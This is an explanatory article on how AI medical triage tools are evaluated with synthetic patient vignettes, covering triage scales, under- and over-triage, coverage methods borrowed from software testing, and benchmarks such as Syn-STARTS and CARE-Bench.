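# Testing AI medical triage with synthetic patient cases: validity, coverage and limits

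## What triage is and why it is tested on invented patients

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and where. Nurses do it at the entrance of an emergency department, and people do it for themselves when they decide whether a symptom can wait. Many people now ask a large language model, a program such as ChatGPT that writes replies to users' messages. In early 2026 OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, reported that about 40 million people a day were seeking health information from its ChatGPT Health service, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

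Researchers mostly test this kind of advice with vignettes. A vignette is one written version of a patient's case, usually a paragraph long, which the tester gives to a person or a program to judge. If the patient is invented, the vignette is synthetic, even when its writer took the details from real data or a clinical guideline. The tester then compares the advice with a reference standard, which consists of the triage level counted as correct for the case and the procedure used to set that level.

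### Two scales

Advice to the public needs only a few levels. In their test of ChatGPT Health, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, had the model choose among four:

- A: monitor the problem at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

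Hospitals need a different scale because they sort people who have already arrived. In the United States, 94% of emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). It has five levels, with level 1 the most urgent, and the nurse chooses one by answering questions in a fixed order. Patients who need a lifesaving intervention right now, such as help with breathing, are level 1. Those who are in a high-risk situation, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress are level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the patient will use before the department admits, transfers or discharges them. Two or more make a level 3, one a level 4, and none a level 5. Finally, the nurse checks the vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation), which can move the patient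 to a more urgent level.

Under the counting rule, two different blood tests count as one resource, a blood test and an X-ray count as two, and tablets and crutches don't count. A patient with a twisted ankle who needs an X-ray and crutches therefore needs one resource and is a level 4.

Levels on one scale do not correspond exactly to levels on the other. The lower ESI levels are based partly on expected workload, and the index has no level for staying at home and no time limit for a doctor to see the patient. Good performance on one scale is therefore weak evidence of good performance on the other.

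A program that advises the public also does a different job from one that assists a triage nurse. The nurse can overrule the program and can see the patient, and the handbook stresses that appearance, breathing, pulse and skin may be enough to spot someone in immediate danger. A person at home types in what they happen to have noticed, often without a single measurement, and decides what to do without a clinician checking the program's advice. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) calls this setting self-triage, meaning advice given before any contact with care on whether to seek it, how soon and at what kind of institution. For these users, the urgency matters more than the name of the disease. Ateev Mehrotra of Harvard Medical School illustrated this in Medical Xpress' *How accurate are symptom checkers?* (2015) with a patient who has fever, headache,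 a stiff neck and confusion. That patient needs to get to an emergency room right away, whether the cause is meningitis or encephalitis.

### What the two errors cost

Under-triage is advice less urgent than the reference standard, and over-triage is advice that is more urgent. Nobody can under-triage a case at the lowest level of urgency or over-triage one at the highest. A program that sends everyone to hospital would therefore get full marks on a test made up entirely of emergencies. One symptom checker, iTriage, recommended emergency care every time in the 2015 data that Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues re-examined in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (2022).

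Under-triage delays treatment for conditions such as sepsis and heart attack, and patients die as a result. The harm from over-triage is more diffuse. Patients get care they did not need, some are frightened, and crowded departments have less time for people who are really ill. Clinicians tolerate more over-triage than under-triage. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* reports that the American College of Surgeons has suggested accepting 5% under-triage and 25% to 35% over-triage for trauma patients, but notes that no standard rate exists for patients in general. The surgeons' figures also come from a setting where a quick scan can downgrade a patient. Over-triage is harder to undo for someone who has driven two hours to an emergency department, because much of the burden is the trip itself.

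Trained nurses make both errors. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared the level nurses assigned with the care patients later received, across 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California. It classed 3.3% of visits as under-triaged and 28.9% as over-triaged. Nurses had assigned level 3 or a less urgent level to about a third of the patients who needed critical interventions. This standard is harsh, because nurses had to predict what care each patient would go on to receive. Still, the results are a useful corrective to any test that treats perfect triage as normal human performance.

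### The 2015 audit and the tests that copied it

The standard design for testing self-triage comes from *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015), which tested 23 free symptom checkers on short fictitious cases. Symptom checkers are websites and apps that ask about symptoms and return possible diagnoses, advice on seeking care, or both. Researchers had already used short fictitious cases to test physicians and their diagnostic software.

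They compiled 45 vignettes from medical sources, including material for teaching and examining students. Fifteen patients needed emergency care (one had a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung), 15 had non-emergency problems for which seeing a doctor was reasonable (such as an ear infection), and 15 could look after themselves (one had a cold). According to Kopka and Feufel, two physicians rated each case independently and then discussed their disagreements. However, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) had listed the audit as giving no information on how it set the triage levels. Five later studies in that review took their answers from the audit.

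The checkers gave the right triage advice in 57% of 532 evaluations, with the worst scoring 33% and the best 78%. They did well on emergencies but badly on cases that called for self-care, where they tended to send people to a doctor. The programs that most often named the right disease were not the ones that gave the best triage advice.

Because the cases were fixed and public, other people could run them again. Schmieding and colleagues did so in 2020 with 22 apps and found a median accuracy of 55.8%, compared with 59.1% in the 2015 data. Although accuracy had barely changed, the apps had become less cautious. Among those able to recommend all three levels, the number of over-triage errors for each under-triage error fell from 2.8 in 2015 to 1.1 in 2020. The apps now missed more than 40% of emergencies.

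The cases needed almost no adaptation for testing language models. In March 2023, Ito, Kadomatsu and colleagues pasted the same 45 cases and the definitions of the three levels into a prompt for GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model (*The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, 2023). Three physicians judged the same cases for comparison. In one case, a 14-year-old boy has vomiting and diarrhoea 18 hours after eating undercooked chicken at a picnic. The vignette gives his heart rate, temperature and abdominal examination findings, and the correct level is non-emergency care.

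| Correct triage level | Symptom checkers, Semigran and colleagues | GPT-4, Ito and colleagues | Three physicians, Ito and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 80% | 87% (13 of 15) | 87% (13 of 15) |
| Non-emergency | 55% | 100% (15 of 15) | 73% (11 of 15) |
| Self-care | 33% | 13% (2 of 15) | 40% (6 of 15) |
| All cases | 57% | 67% (30 of 45) | 67% (30 of 45) |

GPT-4 named the right disease in 44 of the 45 cases but got a third of the triage levels wrong. In each triage error, it recommended non-emergency care.

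Of the three language-model studies with fictitious vignettes in Kopka and colleagues' review, two used the 2015 cases and one used a set derived from them. *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis* also used the 2015 cases, partly because earlier studies had, which is a little circular given how many researchers doubt that the cases resemble real users' complaints. Newer tests tend to use newly written patients but keep the design. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) paired invented personas with Japanese symptom vignettes and restricted the model to ten actions, from watchful waiting to calling an ambulance.

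### Why testers invent the patients

The most practical reason for inventing patients is that grave emergencies are rare. Nurses assigned level 1 to only 0.6% of the visits in Sax and colleagues' data. A tester would need a random sample of roughly 2,400 visits to collect 15 such patients, while a physician can write 15 such cases in an afternoon. The share is presumably even lower among people typing symptoms into a phone, because the patients in the data had already decided to go to hospital.

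Real patient records are also private. Sax and colleagues used records from a single health system and needed approval from its review board. Ito and colleagues used cases that were already published, so they needed neither ethical approval nor consent, and anyone can repeat their study.

The writer of a vignette also decides every fact about the patient. In a real record, no mention of a stiff neck may mean that the neck was fine or that nobody checked, and Sax and colleagues found pain, distress and confusion hard to recover from records. But because a vignette's patient exists only in the text, a program may ask a question that the text does not answer. Before rerunning the 2015 cases, two physicians on Schmieding's team had to add details such as when the main complaint began and how bad the pain was.

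Researchers who invent a patient can change one fact and keep the rest the same. Sax and colleagues found that Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients after adjustment for age, neighbourhood, other illnesses and other factors. But real patients who differ in race also differ in many other ways, and adjustment can account only for what is in the record. Ito and colleagues added one sentence to each prompt stating the patient's race or ethnicity and changed nothing else in the case. Any systematic difference in the replies must therefore come from that sentence.

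Finally, a wrong answer about an invented patient hurts nobody. This matters most when a model is new and no one yet knows how often it tells people with chest pain to stay at home.

Convenience also shapes these tests. Kopka and Feufel recommend at least 45 vignettes per test, but acknowledge that no evidence supports any particular number and that 45 is about as many as one person can write and enter in a reasonable time.

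### Three claims and the evidence each needs

People take the results of such tests as support for at least three different claims, and much of the argument about synthetic cases comes from confusing those claims with one another.

The most modest claim is that the model can fail in a certain way. One case is enough to show this, provided that the patient could exist and the reference standard is defensible. GPT-4 recommended non-emergency care for two of the 15 emergencies in the 2015 set, so it was capable of that mistake, however common such patients are. The tester should also run each case several times, because a failure may appear in one run and not the next. When Ito and colleagues ran the same prompts three times, the triage advice stayed the same in only 36 of 45 cases.

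To show that a feature of the patient changes the advice, a study needs matched vignettes that differ only in that feature, and enough repeated responses to separate its effect from the model's ordinary variation. It does not strictly need a correct answer, because a shift from one level to another is visible whichever level is right. Scoring only for accuracy can hide the shift. When Ito and colleagues described the patients as Hispanic, GPT-4 got 15 emergencies right instead of 13, but 12 non-emergency cases instead of 15 and one self-care case instead of two, so the total fell only from 30 to 28. They found no significant effect of race or ethnicity, which is a fair reading of their numbers. But with 45 cases and that much variation between identical runs, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

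Claiming that a given share of real patients would get wrong advice requires far more evidence, because that share depends on the case mix, the proportions of urgency levels and conditions among the people who actually use the program. A set with 15 cases per level fixes those proportions by design. Suppose that 5% of users had emergencies, 35% needed a non-urgent appointment and 60% could look after themselves. These proportions are made up, but weighting the results by them breaks the tie in the table, with the physicians right 54% of the time and GPT-4 47%. Each percentage used in this calculation comes from only 15 cases, so the gap itself means little, but the example shows that a score on the vignettes cannot be read as a rate among patients.

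Even a test with the right mix of cases would leave out the user, who may describe the symptoms badly or ignore the advice. Kopka and Feufel say that vignettes measure only "technical accuracy". They want any tool that does well on vignettes to be tested next in studies with lay users, and then in a clinical trial with real patients.

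## Choosing scenarios that reach every branch of the decision

A vignette can reveal a failure only in the part of a triage rule that applies to its patient, so testers have to choose which situations to cover before they write any vignettes. They usually collect a fixed number of cases for each triage level, as Semigran and colleagues did. This can leave parts of the rule untested, because patients can reach the same level for quite different reasons.

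### Four tags, seven paths

START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment) is a rule for disasters with many casualties. Responders give each victim a coloured tag: green for minor injuries, yellow for treatment that can wait, red for immediate treatment and black for people who are dead or beyond saving. *Syn-STARTS* (Hagiwara, Nonaka and colleagues, 2025) uses the rule to test language models. In its version, the responder works through five steps and stops as soon as one determines the tag.

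1. If the victim can walk, the tag is green.
2. If the victim is not breathing, the responder opens the airway. A victim who then starts to breathe is red, and one who does not is black.
3. If the victim breathes more than 30 times a minute, the tag is red.
4. If capillary refill (the time colour takes to return to a pressed fingertip) is over two seconds, or there is no pulse at the wrist, the tag is red.
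5. A victim who cannot follow simple commands is red, and one who can is yellow.

There are seven paths through these steps. One ends in green, one in yellow and one in black. The other four end in red, for patients who start breathing only when someone opens the airway, breathe fast, have poor circulation, or fail to follow commands.

Hagiwara and colleagues built a pool of 2,000 synthetic cases, 500 for each tag, and drew test sets from it, including ten with 14 cases per tag. A language model wrote the cases from a prompt that specified the tag but not the path. Suppose, for illustration, that victims who breathe only after a responder opens the airway make up 5% of the red cases. The chance that a set with 14 red cases includes none of these victims is 0.95^14, or about 49%, even if the set is perfectly balanced between tags. A tester drawing at random would need 59 red cases to have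 a 95% chance of including this path at least once, so it is much easier to write a case for it deliberately.

Larger sets give steadier scores. The standard deviation of GPT-4's accuracy across ten sets fell from 5.8 percentage points with 12 cases per set to 1.8 points with 200. But steady scores are not evidence that the cases cover every path. All the sets came from one pool, so a path missing from the pool would be missing from every set, and the scores would agree just as well. A short program could check coverage by sorting the 500 red cases by path and counting them, because each case includes its vital signs in coded form.

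### One abnormal finding at a time

Reaching a branch is not enough to test it. The correct tag is red for one sample case in the paper, a 27-year-old woman with a severe head injury from a car crash. She breathes 32 times a minute, has a pulse at the wrist and a capillary refill of one second, and does not obey commands.

A confused patient with a head injury has a breathing rate of 32. That rate alone makes her red, so a responder would assign the category before reaching the consciousness step. A model that ignored consciousness would still give the right answer. So would a model that ignored her breathing rate, because it would go on to find that she cannot obey commands. A correct answer therefore does not show that the model used her breathing rate, even though the case follows the fast-breathing path.

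Three other red cases in the paper have the same weakness. One victim breathes 38 times a minute and is confused. Another starts to breathe when the airway is opened, but at 32 breaths a minute. The third, a man with a capillary refill of four seconds and no response to commands, is the example of a red case in the prompt for the model that wrote the pool. These patients are believable, since badly injured people often have several things wrong at once, but they are poor tests of any particular step.

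To test one condition, the writer has to keep the others normal. A vignette that tests consciousness could describe a victim who cannot walk, breathes 20 times a minute, has a good pulse and a capillary refill of one second, and does not follow commands. This victim is red only because he does not follow commands. A second vignette, identical except that the victim does follow commands, should be tagged yellow. If a model tags both victims yellow, it either ignores consciousness or applies the criterion incorrectly. If it tags both red, it may be tagging everyone who cannot walk red, an error the first vignette alone would not have revealed.

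The order of the steps also needs a test. Under START, someone who walks over to the responder while breathing 34 times a minute is green, although the same breathing rate makes a victim who can't walk red. A model that tags the walking patient red is arguably giving sensible medical advice, but it is not following START.

### Measures from software testing

Programmers have long had to choose which inputs to test, because nobody can run a program on every possible input. Their methods carry over fairly directly to choosing triage cases.

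An equivalence class is a set of values that the rule treats alike, so in principle one test can stand for all of them. For an adult's breathing, START has three classes: none, up to 30 breaths a minute, and more than 30. Three vignettes that differ only in having rates of 12, 18 and 24 therefore test the same thing. The classes may not match medical judgement. A rate of 6 would alarm a clinician, but START has no lower limit for adults and puts it in the same class as 18. The classes also change with age. In JumpSTART, the version for children, a rate is red if it is below 15 or above 45, so 32 is unremarkable in a five-year-old. Hagiwara and colleagues left children's cases out of their comparison to keep to a single rule.

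Boundary values are the values on either side of the line between two classes. Programmers test them because it is easy to write "at least 30" where the specification has "more than 30". For START, the obvious choices are breathing rates of 29, 30 and 31 breaths a minute. The rule that Hagiwara and colleagues wrote for their case-writing model makes "over 30" red and sends "under 30" to the next step, so it gives no answer for exactly 30. It also gives none for a capillary refill of exactly two seconds. Other descriptions of START make only a rate greater than 30 red, so a victim at exactly 30 goes on to the next step. A tester who does not want to choose between the two can treat the victim as an edge case, meaning a case with two adjacent acceptable levels, here yellow and red. Either way, writing the boundary case reveals the gap in the reference standard before any model is tested on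 it.

Branch coverage is the share of decision branches that at least one test case follows. A branch here is a whole path from the patient's features to a recommendation, so programmers would call this measure path coverage. A test set that misses one of START's seven branches has 86% branch coverage, however many cases it contains.

Branch coverage counts cases like the woman with the head injury, so aviation engineers use a stricter measure for the software that matters most to flight safety. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains this measure with a decision of the form "A or B". START's circulation step, "slow refill or no pulse", has this form.

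- Two victims, one with slow refill and a pulse and one with neither abnormality, produce both outcomes of the step. But the pulse is present in both, so a model that had never learned to consider it would pass.
- Two victims, one with both abnormalities and one with neither, vary both conditions and produce both outcomes. They still cannot catch a model that has misread the rule as "slow refill *and* no pulse".
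- Three victims are enough to catch both mistakes: one with slow refill only, one with no pulse only, and one with neither.

The last set meets modified condition/decision coverage, which requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination takes 2^*n*. In an exercise set by Hayhurst and colleagues, trying all combinations of 36 inputs at 100 tests a second would take nearly 22 years. Modified condition/decision coverage could need as few as 37 tests.

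For a victim who is breathing but cannot walk, START uses four conditions, any of which makes the tag red. This part of the decision can therefore be tested with five cases, one for each condition alone and one with none, instead of all 16 combinations. Three more cases cover walking and the airway.

| Victim (all other findings normal) | Tag |
|---|---|
| Can walk | Green |
| Cannot walk | Yellow |
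| Cannot walk, breathes 34 times a minute | Red |
| Cannot walk, capillary refill of 4 seconds | Red |
| Cannot walk, no pulse at the wrist | Red |
| Cannot walk, does not follow commands | Red |
| Not breathing, starts when the airway is opened | Red |
| Not breathing, even with the airway open | Black |

The airway case that ends in red is an imperfect test, because a patient who has only just resumed breathing is unlikely to be following commands. Conditions in real patients are linked, so the case writer sometimes has to choose between isolating one condition and describing a plausible patient. Eight cases are the minimum needed to reach every path, but one case per path cannot show how often a model fails on that path.

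Pairwise testing is meant to catch a different kind of fault, one that appears only when two features occur together. In self-triage, a light bump on the head may need only watching at home, and taking a blood thinner is no emergency, but a bump on the head in someone who takes a blood thinner is usually a reason to go to hospital. A pairwise set includes every pair of values at least once. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen cases contain every pair. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that one or two factors cause most software failures and that nearly all failures involve six at most. NIST's *Our Research Program* reports that one to four variables triggered the software failures in medical devices. These counts come from conventional programs and may not hold for a language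 model, whose reply may depend on the phrasing of the whole case description.

A pairwise set can also be a very poor test of single conditions. For START's four red conditions, five victims are enough to cover every pair of values: one with no abnormalities and four who each have a different three of the four. Yet a model that ignored any two of the conditions would tag all five correctly, because each red victim would still have at least one abnormality that it checked. The five cases in the table that isolate the conditions would reveal this error, but they include no victim with two abnormalities, so a thorough test needs both kinds of set.

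### Kinds of scenario in self-triage

Advice to the public covers far more complaints than START does and has no five-step rule, so testers tend to choose scenarios by type of patient. In the illustrative examples below, each type tests a different kind of branch.

| Kind of scenario | Example | Branch it probes |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook emergency | One side of the face droops and an arm goes weak | A warning sign that leads straight to emergency care |
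| Emergency evident only from its course | Asthma that needs the inhaler more often each day and responds to it less | Worsening over time, which raises the urgency |
| Benign mimic | Chest pain in a healthy 20-year-old the day after a first rowing session, only when he twists or presses the spot | Findings that make an alarming symptom less urgent |
| Edge case | Three weeks of ordinary back pain | The line between two adjacent levels |
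| Misleading reassurance | Crushing chest pain in a man whose brother says it is heartburn | A detail that should not lower the urgency |
| Rare must-not-miss condition | Sudden tearing pain between the shoulder blades, from a split in the wall of the aorta | A branch that few patients ever take |
| Missing information | "I feel dizzy" and nothing else | The choice between giving advice and asking a question |

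Each kind of case exposes a different shortcut. A model that sends everyone with chest pain to hospital will triage every textbook heart attack correctly, and only the benign mimic will reveal the shortcut. The heart attack and its mimic work best as a pair that differs in the decisive findings and little else, for the same reason as the pair of victims who did and did not follow commands. A case with misleading reassurance likewise needs an otherwise identical case without the reassuring remark, because a wrong answer might otherwise be due to the symptoms themselves.

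Emergencies that become apparent only as symptoms change over time are easy to leave out, because a written case usually describes one moment. They matter in practice because ChatGPT Health did far worse on emergencies that were still developing than on textbook ones. Edge cases are useful in a more limited way. If staying at home and seeing a doctor within a few weeks are both acceptable for a patient with back pain, the case can't distinguish between models that choose one or the other, but it can still catch a model that sends the patient to the emergency department.

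Testers have to add rare conditions deliberately. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared a prompted GPT-5.2 with a tool that combined a statistical model, fixed yes-or-no questions and text from a language model. The main set had 40 vignettes based on hospital records, covering nine common complaints. A separate stress test added 21 cases: five of thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura (a rare and dangerous clotting disorder), and four each of stroke, heart attack, pulmonary embolism and a flare-up of myasthenia gravis (a muscle-weakening disease).

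They ran each case 20 times and took the most frequent urgency level as the tool's answer. GPT-5.2 matched the reference level in 13 of the 21 cases and the other tool in 15. Each tool matched it in one pulmonary embolism case in four. GPT-5.2 gave the correct level in three of the five cases of the clotting disorder, but named the disorder as its main diagnosis in only six of 100 responses. Doctors need blood tests to diagnose the disorder, which makes the low number of correct diagnoses less serious.

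The stress test produced 420 responses from each tool, but for only 21 patients. Heerschap and colleagues point out that repeated runs show how much the output varies but add no new presentations. They also list time-sensitive conditions they did not cover, including sepsis, meningitis, ectopic pregnancy and aortic dissection.

The 40 vignettes also left out most acute neurological presentations. In a separate analysis of 10,030 hospital encounters, GPT-5.2 under-triaged 26.3% of patients with acute neurological complaints, compared with 13.1% of all patients. The other tool under-triaged 58.3% and 29.8%, respectively. The breakdown by complaint was exploratory, but it illustrates the danger of generalising from the branches a test set covers to those it leaves out.

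### When the right response is a question

START has no branch for missing information, because a responder who does not know the breathing rate can count it. A program that advises the public has only what the user has typed. If someone writes only that they feel dizzy, the cause could be a missed meal or a stroke. A conventional vignette supplies all the relevant facts at once, so it does not test how the program handles missing information.

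*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tests whether a model chooses the correct action as a patient discloses more. It contains 500 cases reconstructed from medical dialogues, consultations and patients' messages, each split into up to three stages. At every stage the model receives everything the patient has disclosed so far and writes a reply. The correct action is to ask for the information needed, advise self-care or monitoring, recommend non-urgent care, or recommend urgent care, and it can change between stages. For example, if a user reports only dizziness, the model should first ask for more information. If the user then reports weakness on one side, the model should recommend emergency care, but if the user mentions a skipped meal and a quick recovery, brief self-care advice may be enough.

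Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on 269 stages, and at 74 of these the correct action was to ask. When the models received only the patient's words, they asked in 19.0% of their responses. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. The most common mistake was to recommend non-urgent care straight away. The models recognised urgent cases 73% of the time without the instruction and 76% with it.

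Scoring only the final stage of each case would have missed most of this. On the public part of the test set, models given the instruction were right at 74% of final stages but got every stage right in only 35% of cases. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because final stages have a different mix of correct actions and a case with three stages gives the models more chances to make a mistake.

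Some of the failures may come from how Hua and colleagues coded the replies. GPT-5.5 assigned each reply to a single action, but replies often contain several. When told "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", ChatGPT advised sitting or lying down, listed the signs that call for an ambulance, and then asked questions. Hua and colleagues object that a dizzy person may not find the questions at the end. That is a fair complaint about the layout, but many clinicians might prefer this reply to a bare question because it also protects a user who is having a stroke and never writes back. Two people who checked 120 of the codes agreed with 95% and 85% of them, and asking was among the hardest actions to distinguish from advising self-care.

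The problem remains when the free text is removed. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had models assign probabilities directly to the four actions and counted the most probable one as the choice. It mainly tested Jev, a model built to choose among given options and attach a probability to each. Jev recognised 3 of the 37 points at which clarification was needed, compared with 22 of the 26 urgent ones. Four general-purpose language models recognised 0, 3, 4 and 10 of the 37 clarification points.

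You and colleagues then asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about whether the information was sufficient. It now caught 36 of the 37 points where information was missing, but it also asked for more at 54 of the 98 points where there was already enough. It would have scored 97% on a test made up entirely of incomplete descriptions. Each scenario with missing information therefore needs a matching version of the same patient that includes the missing fact.

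Much also depends on how the tester defines the branch. You et al. tested Jev on 453 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. In one category, the conditional emergency, the need for emergency care depends on facts not yet known. Under the physicians' definition, a good reply may either ask for those facts or explain what to do in each case. Jev picked this category for 86% of the conversations that belonged to it.

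A simulated patient can accidentally prevent a test from reaching the branch for missing information. In the 40-vignette test by Heerschap and colleagues, the simulated patient answered the second tool's questions with only yes or no, and answered no whenever the record did not mention a symptom. 78% of the answers were no, and it is unknown how many of those symptoms a doctor had ruled out and how many no one had asked about. No tool could show in that set-up that it recognises missing information, because a missing fact looked the same as a normal finding.

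### Covering whole guidelines

When testers choose the kinds of scenario by hand, nobody knows how much of a guideline the resulting set covers. A few groups have tried to list a guideline's contents and generate a test for each item.

Lundin, Nakakana and Chabot-Couture (2025), in *From Guidelines to Guarantees*, turned the World Health Organization's 80-page handbook on childhood illness into a graph with more than 200 nodes, such as symptoms, conditions and treatments, and more than 300 links between them. A program then generated 432 multiple-choice questions covering every link. The coverage is complete but narrow, because each question tests only one link. The questions about urgency also name the condition, so the model does not have to identify it from symptoms such as fever. A typical one asks how to classify a 13-month-old with "very severe disease". Even so, the three strongest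 models got only 54% to 60% of the 37 urgency questions right, compared with 71% to 72% of all questions. With so few urgency questions, the margin of error on those scores is about 15 points either way.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, used GPT-5.2 to convert 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines on many areas of medicine into decision trees. They then generated a synthetic case for every path from the first decision to a final one. There were 42,353 paths, about 19 per guideline. They tested 16 models on 7,458 of the cases, with the guideline supplied. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right final decision in 75% of cases when it had the full description, but in only 45% when it had to obtain the facts by asking one question at a time. All the other models also did worse in the second format, which fits the CARE-Bench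 results.

Writing one case per path achieves branch coverage, but it does not ensure that a case has only one abnormal finding or that any case lies near a boundary. *MedGuideX* (2026) offers a somewhat stricter test by generating cases in two variants, one in which the guideline still recommends the original action and another in which it recommends a different one. The model must also state which patient condition determined the action, and it scores zero if it reaches the correct action by the wrong branch. This marking would make the case of the woman with the head injury more useful, because a correct tag would no longer be enough. But a model's explanation does not always reliably describe what produced its answer, so a matched pair is still better evidence.

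All of these figures also depend on a correct list of branches. Lundin and colleagues found that automatic extraction lost the conditional logic in the handbook's colour-coded flowcharts, and a physician on the team had to build the graph by hand. *CPGPrompt* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to convert guidelines into decision trees. The model sometimes miscounted how many criteria a patient had to meet, and it was less precise about timing, such as whether symptoms had lasted more than a given number of weeks. Some emergencies can be recognised only from how they develop over time, which makes these timing branches essential. A list extracted this way may therefore be least reliable for those emergencies, and hand-written sets also contain few of them.

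Chen and colleagues excluded guidelines that consist mainly of flowcharts, although triage rules often take that form. They checked trees, paths and cases from 500 guidelines for consistency with one another and found problems in fewer than 0.5% of paths and fewer than 1% of cases. If the extraction had missed a branch, there would have been no path or case to check, and measured coverage would still have been 100%.

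### The guideline's branches and the model's

Aviation engineers measure both requirements coverage, which is whether every requirement in the specification has a test, and structural coverage, which is how much of the program's code those tests ran. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that requirements coverage is not enough because code can contain behaviour that isn't in the specification, and tests written from the specification may never trigger it.

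For a language model, the measures in this section can only describe how well the cases cover the guideline. The model has no line of code for breathing rates over 30. It calculates its replies from billions of numbers, and nobody can isolate the part that handles confused patients and check whether a test has reached it. A model could tag all eight START victims correctly and still fail on a ninth whose description differs only in wording. It may also react to details that START leaves out, such as the victim's job or swearing, and even full coverage of the guideline would not reveal this.

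Lamy, Ellini and colleagues (2013), in *Use of the C4.5 machine learning algorithm*, tested software that advised doctors on type 2 diabetes. They ran it on an exhaustive set of inputs and had a learning algorithm build a decision tree that reproduced the outputs. They could then compare the tree with the guideline without having to look inside the software.

A tester could try the same with START and a language model. For victims who are breathing, the ability to walk and the four red conditions give 32 combinations. Running each one ten times would produce 320 responses, and a decision tree fitted to them would show whether the model's tags depended on breathing rate. But the tree would describe the model's behaviour only for the wording the tester had used. The diabetes software could be tested exhaustively because it took its inputs in a fixed form, whereas a language model accepts any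 description of a victim.

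## Writing the cases and checking them

Once a tester has chosen a scenario, a writer turns it into a paragraph about a patient. The writer decides which measurements to include, how the patient talks and what to leave out. Any of these choices can make the case easier to triage than the real patients it represents.

### Where the facts come from

| Source of the facts | What the tester controls | Errors it invites |
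|---|---|---|
| Clinicians working from guidelines | The deciding facts and the rule behind the answer | Patients who match the guideline too neatly |
| Teaching material | The diagnosis and the level of difficulty | Textbook presentations with public answers |
| Aggregate statistics | How often each kind of patient appears | Composite patients, and few rare ones |
| Hospital records | Which real patients to include | Gaps that the writer fills by guesswork |
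| A language model | The number and format of the cases | Stereotypes, repetitive wording and the model's own mistakes |

The cases in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* are based on clinical guidelines. One physician compiled the literature for 30 scenarios, with 85 citations to guidelines from 58 professional societies and expert bodies. This makes the reference answers easier to defend. But unlike real patients, a writer who has just read the guideline knows which symptoms it lists.

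Cases for students usually have one right diagnosis and enough information to reach it. *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis* excluded only three of the 45 cases from the 2015 audit for lacking a distinct diagnosis.

*A Data-Driven Framework for Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes from Nationwide Triage Data* uses statistics to build vignettes from a sample of 50,000 real triage assessments in Germany. The researchers grouped similar assessments. For each of the 514 groups, a program constructed one representative set of answers to the triage questions, and a language model turned it into prose. Each vignette is weighted by the number of real assessments in its group. However, the program also favoured sets with many answered questions, so the composites averaged 4.3 more answers than the real assessments in their groups. They also overrepresented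 women by 13.5 percentage points. Twenty of the 121 recorded symptoms appeared in none of the composites, and though each of these was rare in the sample, some dangerous conditions are also rare.

Records provide combinations of findings that really occurred, but they rarely work as vignettes without editing. For *Triage Performance Across Large Language Models, ChatGPT, and Untrained Doctors*, a doctor converted 124 cases from one day in a Düsseldorf emergency department, leaving out detailed test results, changing some values by up to 5% and adding vital signs where triage seemed to need them. A 5% increase would move a breathing rate of 30 to above 31, which turns a yellow START victim red. Experienced triage instructors then rated the finished vignettes, so their ratings fit the edited text but not necessarily the original patient.

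*Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* used cases that had been reported to the authorities because the original triage was wrong. The symptom checker got 91% of them right. These cases are valuable because someone has already misjudged them. However, a writer who knows the outcome may make the decisive symptom more prominent than it was at the time.

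### Syn-STARTS, step by step

Hagiwara and colleagues used a pipeline called Syn-STARTS to build their pool of 2,000 synthetic disaster victims. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, a description of the START rule, an example and the tag they wanted. The model had to return the tag, a structured set of vital signs and a short narrative. Programs then ran three checks.

1. They applied START to the vital signs and compared the result with the tag.
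2. They tested the vital signs for plausibility. For example, a victim who can walk must have a pulse at the wrist.
3. They compared the narrative with the vital signs.

If a case failed any check, the pipeline discarded it and generated another.

The first check is the strongest because it doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. A victim with a yellow tag and a breathing rate of 34 can't get into the pool. The third check is weaker, as the woman with the head injury illustrates. Her structured data says she does not obey commands, but the narrative describes her only as confused and disoriented, and many disoriented people can still squeeze a hand when asked. Her red tag is still correct because her breathing rate alone makes her red. If her breathing had been normal, a model reading the narrative would have had to guess between yellow and red, and the scoring would have counted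 yellow as an error.

All three checks also look at one case at a time. They would pass 500 red victims who were nearly identical.

### What the validation measured

Hagiwara and colleagues compared their cases with TRIAGE, a public set that other researchers had compiled from START training material. TRIAGE has 54 cases, excluding those involving children. Three doctors tried to pick out the synthetic case in 20 pairs, each made up of one case from each set with the same tag, but could not tell the two apart.

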